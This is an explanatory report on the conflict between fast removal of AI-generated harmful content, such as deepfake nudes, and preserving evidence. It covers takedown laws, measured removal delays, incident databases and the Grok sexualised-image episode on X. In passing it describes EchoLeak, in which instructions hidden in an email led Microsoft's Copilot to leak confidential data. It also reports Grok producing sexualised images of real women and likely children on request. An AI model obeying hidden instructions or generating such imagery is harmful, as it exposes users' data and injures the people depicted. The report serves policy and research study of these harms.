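# Removing harmful AI content quickly while preserving the evidence

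## What counts as evidence of an AI-enabled harm, and who needs it?

An AI-enabled harm is harm to people caused at least partly by something an AI system made, altered, spread or advised on. One example is the use of a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to hand over her savings. Another is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images, real or AI-generated, published without the consent of the person shown. When the harm comes from online content, the usual remedy is to remove that content, and some laws give platforms only hours or days to do so. But the content and the platform's records about it are often the best evidence of what happened.

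Evidence here means any record that lets someone who was not there establish what an AI system produced, who asked for it, who saw it, or what a company did once it knew. This definition is broader than what a court would admit. A screenshot that a judge would distrust may still be enough to persuade a school to act, and a researcher counting cases can work from a table with no images.

### Takedown, deletion and the loss of records

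When people say a platform "deleted" a post, the company may have done any of several things. A takedown makes content unavailable to the public on a service, whether or not the company keeps a copy. Deletion erases the stored copy so that nobody can recover it. The company may also have erased its records about the post, such as who uploaded it, who complained and when a moderator acted. A company can take down an image within an hour and keep the file for a year, or leave an image online long after erasing the log of who viewed it.

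A takedown by itself destroys no evidence, because the file stays on the company's servers and a court can order the company to produce it. But it does limit who can reach the file. A victim who never took a screenshot, or a journalist who had only the link, now depends on the company's goodwill or a judge's order. For someone without a lawyer, this may be almost as bad as if the file had been destroyed. The company can still reverse the takedown, though, as long as it has not deleted the file.

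Investigators need both the file and the records about it. If the file is erased, an investigator could still use the records to show that an account posted something at 22:14 and that 300 people opened it, but would struggle to show what it depicted. Nobody can say where a picture came from if its records are erased, even if the file survives.

Companies also have good reasons to delete harmful content. A stored copy can leak, an employee can misuse it, and possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries.

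### What one incident leaves behind

In an invented example, a boy copies a photograph of a 14-year-old classmate from her social media page on a Monday evening and feeds it to an undressing app, which returns a fake nude. He posts it on a platform at 22:14 from an account that doesn't use his name. By morning, 300 accounts have opened it and 12 have shared it. The girl's mother complains at 8:00, and the platform removes the image at 14:00. The records of those 16 hours are on the boy's phone and on the servers of the app operator and the platform.

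| Record | Who holds it | What an investigator can establish with it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file and its metadata | The boy; perhaps the app and the platform | What the image shows; sometimes the time, device and software | He wipes his phone; many platforms strip metadata at upload |
| Prompt and output log | The app's operator | That an AI system made the image, from which photograph, at whose request | Early, when the operator's storage period ends, if it kept a log at all |
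| Model version and settings | The operator or the model's developer | Which system produced the image and which safeguards were on | Early, if an update replaces the version and nobody logs the change |
| Posting account | The platform | Who was behind it, through an email address, phone number or connection data | After the user closes the account and the company purges it |
| Views and shares | The platform | How far the image spread and who passed it on | Detailed logs may expire while the totals remain |
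| Complaints | The platform and the mother | When the company learned of the image | Late, because the mother has her own copy |
| The platform's decision | The platform | What the company did, when and under which rule | Late, because the company needs it for appeals |

On a service with disappearing messages, the post itself can be the first evidence lost, often followed by the app's log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a proposal for investigating failures of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, listed how long some large developers stored data. Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The operator of an undressing app has less reason to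 keep a log than these established companies with published policies, because the log is evidence against the operator.

A harm can take much longer than 30 days to surface. In Westfield, New Jersey, a boy copied photographs of several schoolmates from their social media accounts in the summer of 2023, made fake nudes with an AI app and shared them in a Snapchat group, according to court documents described in *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024). The school began to investigate in late October, by which time a 30-day log of his activity would probably have been empty.

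The prompts and settings that would explain how the image was made tend to be lost before the complaints and decisions that document the platform's conduct. This makes it harder to learn about the AI system.

### Who needs which records

Often, a victim first needs to be believed. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, describe a case in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana. On the morning of 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends told their school counsellor that AI-generated nudes were circulating. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, because pupils were sharing the images on Snapchat, where messages vanish seconds after viewing. The principal checked again at two o'clock and found no pictures. Fifteen minutes later, on the school bus, a boy was showing them to a friend. The girl hit him, and the school expelled her.

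A photograph taken on the bus supported her account, and the superintendent said the bus video showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images. The sheriff's office eventually charged two boys with ten counts each. The case shows what can happen to a complainant when the adults around her have no images to examine. It is not an argument against removal, because no platform had taken anything down in response to a complaint.

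Later, victims also need proof that the copies are gone. Westfield's principal wrote to parents that the school believed "any created images have been deleted and are not being circulated". One victim sued the boy and his parents, and TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) reported her complaint that the police had never established how far the images had spread or whether anyone had deleted them. Nobody can verify an assurance like the principal's without some record of the images and where they went.

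Police and courts need admissible evidence that connects an act to a person. According to TAPinto, the plaintiff in the Westfield case said police told her family in January 2024 that they could not pursue charges at that time, because the accused boy and potential witnesses would not speak to them or hand over their devices. The school had interviewed pupils, but the mayor and the police chief said that interviews without a parent or lawyer present were inadmissible.

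Account records can sometimes help identify who spread harmful images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported on a harassment suit over nude photographs, which was not presented as an AI case. The plaintiff used subpoenaed company data to tie the Instagram account spreading the pictures to an older online post by the alleged culprit.

The app's own log is harder to get. In a suit against the undressing app ClothOff, the plaintiff named an owner incorporated in the British Virgin Islands and developers who apparently live in Minsk, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5. Fortune (2024) reported that another such service, when contacted by the Associated Press, replied that its chief executive "moves throughout the USA" but offered no evidence. Even if these services have logs, a New Jersey court may be unable to obtain them.

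A regulator that supervises the platform mostly needs to know when things happened. In the invented example, it would look at the six hours between the complaint and the takedown, and at the corresponding interval for thousands of other complaints. It can measure these intervals without opening any pictures. It needs the content only when the dispute is over whether the platform judged it correctly.

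Auditors, the outside examiners who test whether a system works as its maker describes, need the technical records that disappear early. Ezell and colleagues showed why with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. They could not tell from the public advisories whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised the difference and followed the commands anyway. The two faults might need different repairs. To find out which occurred, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the log of changes to Copilot's defences.

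Researchers want many cases and seldom need names. A count of reported harms can rise because AI systems have become more harmful, because more people use them, or because journalists report more of the harms. To separate these causes, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use an approach from epidemiology. They estimate the harm and the exposure to it independently, then compare the two trends. They argue that sexual deepfakes are now so common that researchers need population surveys and data from the platforms to track them, rather than individual reports.

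One archive cannot meet all these needs. Police want the original file and a name. Researchers can do without both, but they need thousands of cases, including ones nobody reported to the police. The victim wants as few people as possible to have the image, so a collection open to every researcher would harm her again.

### Incident databases

An incident database is a public catalogue of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The idea comes from transport, where investigators keep records of past accidents so that engineers can avoid repeating them. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide which to include. It covers alleged harms and near-harms, so an entry requires at least one third-party report but not proof.

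Most of those reports are news articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID in about May 2026, built from 5,866 submissions. Of these submissions, 123 named contributors supplied 4,932, and anonymous contributors supplied the rest. The database's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 submissions, more than half of the total. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added another 148 incidents from May to July.

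The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a more automated catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and irrelevant stories. The OECD does not verify the articles and acknowledges that they probably cover only some incidents and hazards. It plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

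Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor in about May 2026, and by mid-September the OECD's combined total was about 17,048. The gap between the monitor's count and the AIID's is a poor guide to how many incidents actually occur, partly because the monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, so a case that returns to the news months later can become a second entry.

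The Westfield case is Incident 597 in the AI Incident Database. The entry has 57 reports, most of them linked to both the original page and a copy at the Internet Archive. A reader can learn what the principal wrote and what the mother of one victim said. The entry rightly omits the images, but it also lacks the prompts, the app's settings and Snapchat's records. Ezell and colleagues found that the public databases they examined lacked this kind of information too.

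Mengesha and colleagues list, in order, the conditions a harm must meet to reach a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise that AI played a part. There must be a record that "is created and survives". That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. A fake nude that vanishes before anyone outside the class has seen it may leave no such record.

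Other research depends on the records that survive. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of cyberattacks, makes this dependence explicit by grading its entries. It counts an attack as confirmed only when an investigator, victim, government or AI provider backs the claim with evidence such as recovered prompts or the provider's usage data. In mid-November 2026, 146 of its 289 entries met that standard.

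### Why speed and evidence conflict

One reason to remove harmful images quickly is that each viewer can save a copy, and a takedown on one service does not remove copies elsewhere. In Lafourche Parish, only one school day passed between the girls' first complaint and the scene on the bus. The girl who was expelled later skipped meals and needed therapy for depression and anxiety. The images, the disbelief and the expulsion all contributed, and nobody can determine how much harm each caused. Child-exploitation experts told Singer that such images can damage victims' mental health, reputations and physical safety. The Westfield plaintiff described an indefinite fear because the images "almost inevitably make their way onto the Internet", according to her complaint as quoted in The Westfield Leader (2024). It is indefensible to ask someone in her position to let the content stay up a little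 longer so that others can study it.

A harm that leaves no record is hard to prove, count or prevent. Without evidence, the person who made an abusive image may go unpunished and the app that generated it may stay in business, leaving both free to harm more people. Legislators who ask how often this happens get a figure based on the cases that reached the newspapers.

Companies could avoid much of the conflict between quick removal and preserving evidence by hiding content immediately and keeping a secured copy, because the harm comes from people viewing the content, and a stored copy can still serve as proof. Some conflict would remain. A victim may reasonably object to a company keeping a sexual image of her, however securely it is stored. Public incident databases also depend on journalists, who can report only what they or their sources have seen, so a takedown can keep an incident out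 of the public record even when the company keeps a copy.

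## How fast must harmful AI content come down, and does speed reduce harm?

In the invented case of the classmate's fake nude, the platform removed the image six hours after the mother complained. US law would have allowed 48 hours and India's rules two, while the EU's general platform law sets no deadline in hours. These laws also differ in what starts the countdown, which can matter more than the length of the deadline because an image may circulate for days before anyone reports it.

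### The deadlines

| Law | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them | Platform duties in force since 19 May 2026 |
| EU terrorist-content regulation (2021/784) | One hour | A removal order from a national authority | In force since June 2022 |
| EU Digital Services Act | No fixed time | Knowledge of illegal content, usually through a notice | In force for all platforms since February 2024 |
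| India's amended IT rules | Three hours; two for intimate images | A court or government order; for intimate images, a complaint | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| UK rule on intimate images | 48 hours | A report to the platform | Government proposal, February 2026 |

The EU's one-hour rule sets the shortest deadline, but it covers only terrorist content that an official has already decided is illegal. The platform doesn't have to assess the material and mainly needs someone on duty to carry out the order. Before an authority sends a company its first order, it must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours ahead. The rule covers both AI-generated and filmed propaganda, but it would not help the girl in the example.

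India used to give platforms 36 hours to obey an order and 24 hours to act on a complaint about intimate images. It cut both limits in amendments mainly about synthetic media, but the shorter limits also apply to real material.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, platforms must handle notices "in a timely manner". A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and fails to remove or block it "expeditiously". German and Austrian laws used to be more exact, giving platforms 24 hours to take down plainly unlawful posts and a week for less obvious cases (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*). The DSA's looser wording gives platforms time to examine difficult cases, but it sets no fixed deadline that a victim can show a platform missed.

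The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similarly open standard, requiring platforms to take illegal content down "swiftly" once they know of it. In February 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would set a fixed 48-hour limit for intimate images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The limit needed Parliament's approval and a start date before it could apply to any platform.

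### How the US removal process works

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. It immediately made publishing NCII a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the platform duties apply to services open to the public that mainly host what users post, and to services that regularly publish NCII.

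U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires the person shown in an image, or someone authorized to act for them, to sign a removal request, give enough information to locate the image, state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and supply contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". A request without a signature may not be valid, in which case the 48-hour period has not started.

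The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says that the 48-hour limit also applies to copies, and that the person complaining need not report each copy or have an account. It also says platforms should give each request a number, so that the victim, the company and the police know they are discussing the same image. That number could later help an investigator match a complaint to a decision.

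The word "identical" may not cover edited copies, because a cropped or captioned picture is arguably a different file. The FTC suggests but does not require hashing, which computes a code from an image so that software can recognise it when someone uploads it again. Platforms can share these codes through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors, and through StopNCII.org for images of adults.

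It is also unclear how far the act covers companies whose software makes the images. The National Law Review listed tools that generate pictures without hosting them among the unsettled cases. The FTC nevertheless began with such companies, warning 12 "nudify" sites in May 2026 that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. A violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

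These letters were warnings. In September the FTC was still gathering complaints, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to come forward if a platform had missed the deadline. The first sentence under the act, also in September, was given to an individual. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The act's maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor, so his term reflects more than a single count of publishing a deepfake.

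### What a few hours are worth

How much fast removal helps depends on how quickly people would otherwise have seen and shared the content. *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content* (Rizoiu and Schneider, 2023) describes a model in which a harmful post produces further harmful posts, called "offspring", which can produce offspring of their own. In this model, a post's half-life is the time it takes to generate half of its offspring, so a short half-life means that most of the spread happens early.

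The same idea gives a rough estimate of how much exposure a removal prevents. Suppose the half-life is constant, so that half of the remaining exposure occurs in each half-life. If *h* is the half-life and *t* is the time from posting to removal, removal prevents a share of 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the total exposure. With a half-life of 24 hours, removal after 48 hours, or two half-lives, prevents a quarter of the exposure. The half-lives below are illustrative.

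| Half-life | Removed after 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5% prevented | Almost none | Almost none |
| 6 hours | 71% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 days | 99% | 91% | 82% |

Removing a post after 48 hours therefore prevents almost none of the first wave of views on a fast-moving feed, but it prevents most of the exposure on a site where people find videos through search for weeks. Removal after three hours instead of 48 makes the most difference for posts in the middle of the table. For a post with a half-life of one hour, even removal after three hours comes too late for most viewers.

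Times in the table run from posting, but most legal deadlines run from a complaint. In the invented example, the mother complained nearly ten hours after the boy posted the image. With a 24-hour half-life, a quarter of the exposure had already happened by then, so no deadline that starts with her complaint could have prevented it. The platform removed the image six hours after the complaint, which would have prevented 63% of the total exposure. Removal at the 48-hour limit under US law would have prevented 19%, and removal at India's two-hour limit would have prevented 71%.

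Early removal is more valuable than this simple calculation suggests, because reposts lead to further reposts. Suppose each harmful post leads directly to 0.8 others on average. Those lead to 0.64 more, then 0.51, and so on, for a total of four. If the platform removes every post in the chain 24 hours after it appears, and the half-life is also 24 hours, each post leads to only 0.4 others and the total falls to about 0.67. Halving the direct spread therefore cuts the total by 83%, but only if the platform catches every repost, including altered ones.

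Rizoiu and Schneider concluded that faster moderation is always better, but that removing a harmful post after 24 hours could still cut the number of further harmful posts it generates by up to 50%. They thought the DSA's approach could work even on X, where posts have short half-lives. They measured harm by counting posts, which is a poor proxy for the injury to one person. A fake nude that reaches 30 classmates may hurt a girl more than one that reaches 3,000 strangers, and the classmates may all see it in the first hour.

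### How long illegal content actually stays up

Truong and colleagues measured how long platforms actually took to remove illegal content, using records that platforms submit to an EU database of moderation decisions. They calculated the time between posting and removal for about 512,000 decisions from 2024, all those in which a platform had explicitly classified content as illegal. They then fitted a curve to each platform's delays to estimate the average time illegal content stayed up.

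| Platform | Decisions studied | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages mix different kinds of material. Copyright violations made up 92% of the YouTube decisions, so its average is weak evidence about intimate images. TikTok reported on intimate images separately, and the estimated average for 12,271 of them was six days. On the fitted curve, roughly 85% of such images would still be up a day after posting. The researchers call their estimates optimistic because the curve underweights the longest delays. They excluded X because its data looked suspicious.

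To find out what such delays do, the team simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter data. Simulated users posted and reshared what appeared in their feeds. At each step, the program removed some of the illegal posts, at a rate that produced the chosen average delay. For each setting, the researchers ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without, and compared how much illegal content remained in circulation and how many users saw it.

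Average delays below nine hours cut both the amount of illegal content in circulation and the number of users who saw any of it by about 95% or more. When the average delay was a day, removal reduced the number of users who saw any by only about 60%. When it was more than 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation. By this estimate, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were removing illegal content too late to affect its spread.

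The simulation supports removing content quickly, but its exact thresholds are less certain. It assumed that illegal posts were as appealing as any other post. If people share fake nudes more eagerly than ordinary pictures, a delay does more harm than the simulation suggests. It also left out recommended posts from accounts a user does not follow, although much of TikTok works this way. Platforms classify more than 99% of the content they act on as a breach of their own rules rather than as illegal, so the records cover a small and possibly unusual share of removals.

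In the platforms' own reports for 2024, the median time between receiving a notice and acting on it was less than 24 hours. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the long delay occurs before anyone has detected or reported the content. On a large platform that already acts on most notices within a day, a 48-hour limit would speed up only the slow cases. Finding the image sooner, through easier reporting or hashing, could save more time than shortening the deadline.

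### Reporting a deepfake on X in 2024

A platform's median removal time can hide a category of complaint that it neglects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X before the US removal duty existed. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

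The experiment was small and covered one platform, but a difference of 25 removals to none is unlikely to be due to chance. It also shows that X could act within about a day when it had a legal reason to. US copyright law protects a platform from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes reported material, and in 2024 no comparable federal rule covered intimate images. Copyright was a poor substitute for such a rule, because the person shown in a picture often does not own the rights to it.

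Since May 2026, federal law has set a deadline for handling requests to remove intimate images, with a possible fine for missing it, and X was among the companies that received the FTC's reminder. The audit therefore shows how X behaved before it had this duty, and would have to be repeated to show how X behaves now. Reporting forms have also changed, though unevenly. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* described an Instagram reporting flow in which a small note at the bottom of the screen led to a separate form outside the app. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

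The worst delays may occur outside large platforms. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a related study of copyright reports about intimate images, found that web hosts removed only 4% of reported addresses within 48 hours. The sites with the most reports of non-commercial images were small. The researchers called for shorter deadlines that authorities could enforce against both small and large sites.

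Some site operators also have little wish to comply. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three forums that host sexual deepfakes. In that period the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such material, shut down after losing a service provider. They used activity in each forum's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without these events. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums, and the researchers found no evidence that the forums were taking material down.

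On one of the three, the increase began before either event, so something else may have contributed. The data also end almost eight months before the platform duties began, so the study tested the effect of a new law and a closure, not a 48-hour deadline. The results do suggest that a fast takedown on Instagram may have little effect on a copy on a forum whose users come for deepfakes.

### The case that short deadlines remove lawful content

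A platform with 48 hours and thousands of requests has to guess in some cases, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives it a reason to remove content when unsure. It can be fined for leaving up an unlawful image, but it is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith, provided the circumstances made the image look unlawful. Critics described by the National Law Review expect companies to respond by removing too much, including satire, art and journalism. In line with that prediction, the law firm Latham & Watkins told platforms to "err on the side of removing potentially unlawful deepfakes" unless the content is clearly lawful.

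The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person who posted the image little recourse. Under US copyright law, a user can dispute a removal by sending a counter-notice, and the platform must generally restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The Act's removal section has no such process and does not require the platform to tell the user about the removal. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and to let users challenge it free of charge for at least six months.

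The removal process also covers more images than the criminal offense does. To convict someone of publishing an image of an adult, prosecutors must show that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. A removal request has no equivalent requirement, so a politician could use one against a newsworthy photograph. The law's removal section also sets no penalty for a false request. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critique on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Congress passed the bill with minimal debate despite serious free-speech and due-process concerns.

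France's Constitutional Council accepted a version of this objection in 2020, when it struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline. According to Truong and colleagues' summary of the ruling, deciding whether content is unlawful often requires judgment, and the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a court. That reasoning is strongest for content such as alleged hate speech or defamation, where legality depends on context, and weaker for a nude image of an identifiable teenager.

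Evidence that deadlines cause wrongful removals is weaker than the argument about incentives. Truong and colleagues cite a report by the Future of Free Speech project on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube over two weeks in 2023. At least 98.9% of those comments were legal in Germany, which then had a 24-hour rule, compared with about 95% in Sweden, which had no such rule, and between 87.5% and 92% in France. These figures include comments that users deleted themselves and lawful comments that broke a platform's rules, so they do not measure how many removals were mistakes or how many a deadline caused.

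Advocates for victims reply that leaving up an abusive image does more damage than wrongly removing a lawful one, because a platform can restore a lawful picture after a few days but cannot make classmates forget a nude. They can also point to the audit of X. The platform had no legal deadline to meet, and in three weeks it removed none of the test images that the researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. These are strong reasons for a short deadline on intimate images in particular, but they do not justify denying the poster an appeal. Advocates are also divided. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US group that campaigns against image abuse, welcomed the act's criminal offence in 2025 but warned that the removal provision was open to misuse.

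Truong and colleagues propose that platforms remove obvious cases at once and show doubtful content to fewer people while they review it. Reducing reach might work for a disputed political post, but it would not protect the girl in the example, because her classmates were passing the image to one another without needing an algorithm to find it. For intimate images, a platform would do better to hide the picture completely when it receives a plausible request and review the decision afterwards.

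No one yet knows how often the US process removes lawful material. *Hey Platforms*, an appeal from the technology-policy site Techdirt, asks companies to publish how many requests they receive and reject, how long removal takes and how many takedowns they reverse. Without the number of reversals in particular, both sides are arguing from incentives rather than data. The act's removal process doesn't require platforms to keep the files they would need to reverse a takedown.

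## How much evidence disappears, and what does that do to research?

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posted more than four million images on X. Many showed real women, and some showed children, whom users had asked Grok to undress or put in bikinis. The episode is a good test of what removal does to evidence because several outside groups counted these images while most were still public, and one group checked a week later how many of the worst were left.

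A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Grok also has its own app and website, and a chat function inside X. Other people can open images from those services only if the user shares a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Outside groups could therefore sample only part of what Grok made.

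Image requests to Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the output of Grok's X account at 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. X limited the account's image tool to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would no longer show real people in revealing clothing.

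### What the outside groups counted

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes an early collection by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms. The group collected 20,000 of the account's images on 2 January and used a Google model to label what each one showed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of the same size from a slightly later period, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduced its figures. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the account for one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

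| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample; no total |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
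| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | The same 20,000 | Sexualised images of likely children | 0.5%, or about 23,000 |

The totals come from scaling up a random sample. If *k* of the *n* images in the sample belong to a category, and the account posted *N* images, the estimated total for that category is *N* × *k*/*n*. CCDH used an *N* of about 4.6 million, so each image in its sample stood for about 231 others. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, which gave an estimated total of 3,002,712, and 101 sexualised images of likely children, which gave 23,338.

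The estimate of 3 million is more precise than the estimate for children. The standard formula for a random sample gives the 3 million a 95% margin of error of about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on just 101 images, and the same formula gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither margin accounts for labelling mistakes. If 20 of those 101 images actually showed young-looking adults, the estimate for children would fall by about 4,600.

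Definitions affect these estimates more than chance does. CCDH counted a realistic picture of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts. CCDH therefore could not tell an edited photograph of a real woman from a picture of someone who does not exist. The 3 million figure is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims is unknown. The Times counted only women, which helps explain its lower figure.

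The counts of children differ for similar reasons. In the AI Forensics sample, about 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but many of those people were fully dressed. Bouchaud examined that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. CCDH's count of 101 covered different days and a broader category, which included sexual poses.

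The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that runs a hotline for reports of CSAM. Its analysts found images of girls aged 11 to 13, which they judged criminal under UK law, on a forum whose users boasted of having made such images with Grok, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). MLex's *X’s Grok linked to child sexual imagery, Internet Watch Foundation says* (2026) specifies that the forum was on the dark web, not X. The discovery is strong evidence that Grok could produce illegal material, but it doesn't show how often it did so, and no sample of public posts on X would have included those images.

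### Which counts nobody can repeat

On 15 January, CCDH rechecked the 101 images of likely children and found only 29 still public in posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The other 72 had disappeared between one and two and a half weeks after Grok posted them. The removals were good for the children but incomplete. CCDH found that image files from removed posts still opened for anyone who had their direct web addresses, which a researcher starting that day would not have had.

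Suppose such a researcher had drawn a new sample from the posts still public and found 29 images where CCDH had found 101. Scaling up in the same way, the researcher would have estimated about 6,700 sexualised images of children instead of 23,000, and could not have told from the new sample that this estimate was too low.

Changes to the feature also meant that researchers could not reliably learn how Grok had behaved earlier by asking it for the same kinds of images again. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in its first sample to under 10% in a second, taken on 13 and 14 January. The group took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards. But the people making requests had changed too. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before X restricted the tool and virtually all of them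 afterwards. The second sample is therefore useful evidence of how Grok behaved in mid-January, but weak evidence of how it behaved in December.

Even the early samples may have missed some of the worst images. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they began sweeps for abusive content on 28 December, five days before AI Forensics started collecting, and even a partly effective sweep removes the most serious images first. Most of what AI Forensics collected was still online when it reported, so the overall loss by then was probably small.

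The counts are also hard to reconcile. CCDH's total works out at about 11,400 images an hour, compared with Oh's 6,700. The gap could come from the day Oh chose or from her definition, and applying both definitions to the same images would help find out. AI Forensics kept records of the child images it found but declined to publish them, to avoid adding to the harm. That was the right decision, but it means that anyone who wants to check the group's labels needs its cooperation.

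The companies were better placed to count, but their figures did not establish a total. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for an estimate of the harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had made, X replied that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for its separate app and website. X also said its measures had cut violations by about half, but did not make clear from what total. The commissioner cited the outside estimates and took no position on how many deepfakes there were.

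European regulators may be able to learn more, because the European Commission has ordered X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026. They were still investigating when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* on 3 December. The DSA requires large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Counts made by outsiders are among the few kinds of evidence that can contradict a company's assessment of itself.

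### Why a late sample understates harm

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from the members that remain. It arises here because platforms try to remove the worst material first. Suppose users post 10,000 AI-edited images, 2,000 severe and 8,000 mild, and the platform removes 90% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Posted | Removed | Still public |
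|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Mild | 8,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,400 | 6,600 |
| Severe share | 20% | 53% | 3% |

A researcher who samples the public posts after removal will find that 3% are severe, when the true share was 20%. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Knowing that 34% of all posts were removed doesn't help much either, because scaling up the 200 remaining severe images by that overall rate gives only about 300. To recover the original count of 2,000, the researcher has to know that the platform removed 90% of the severe images.

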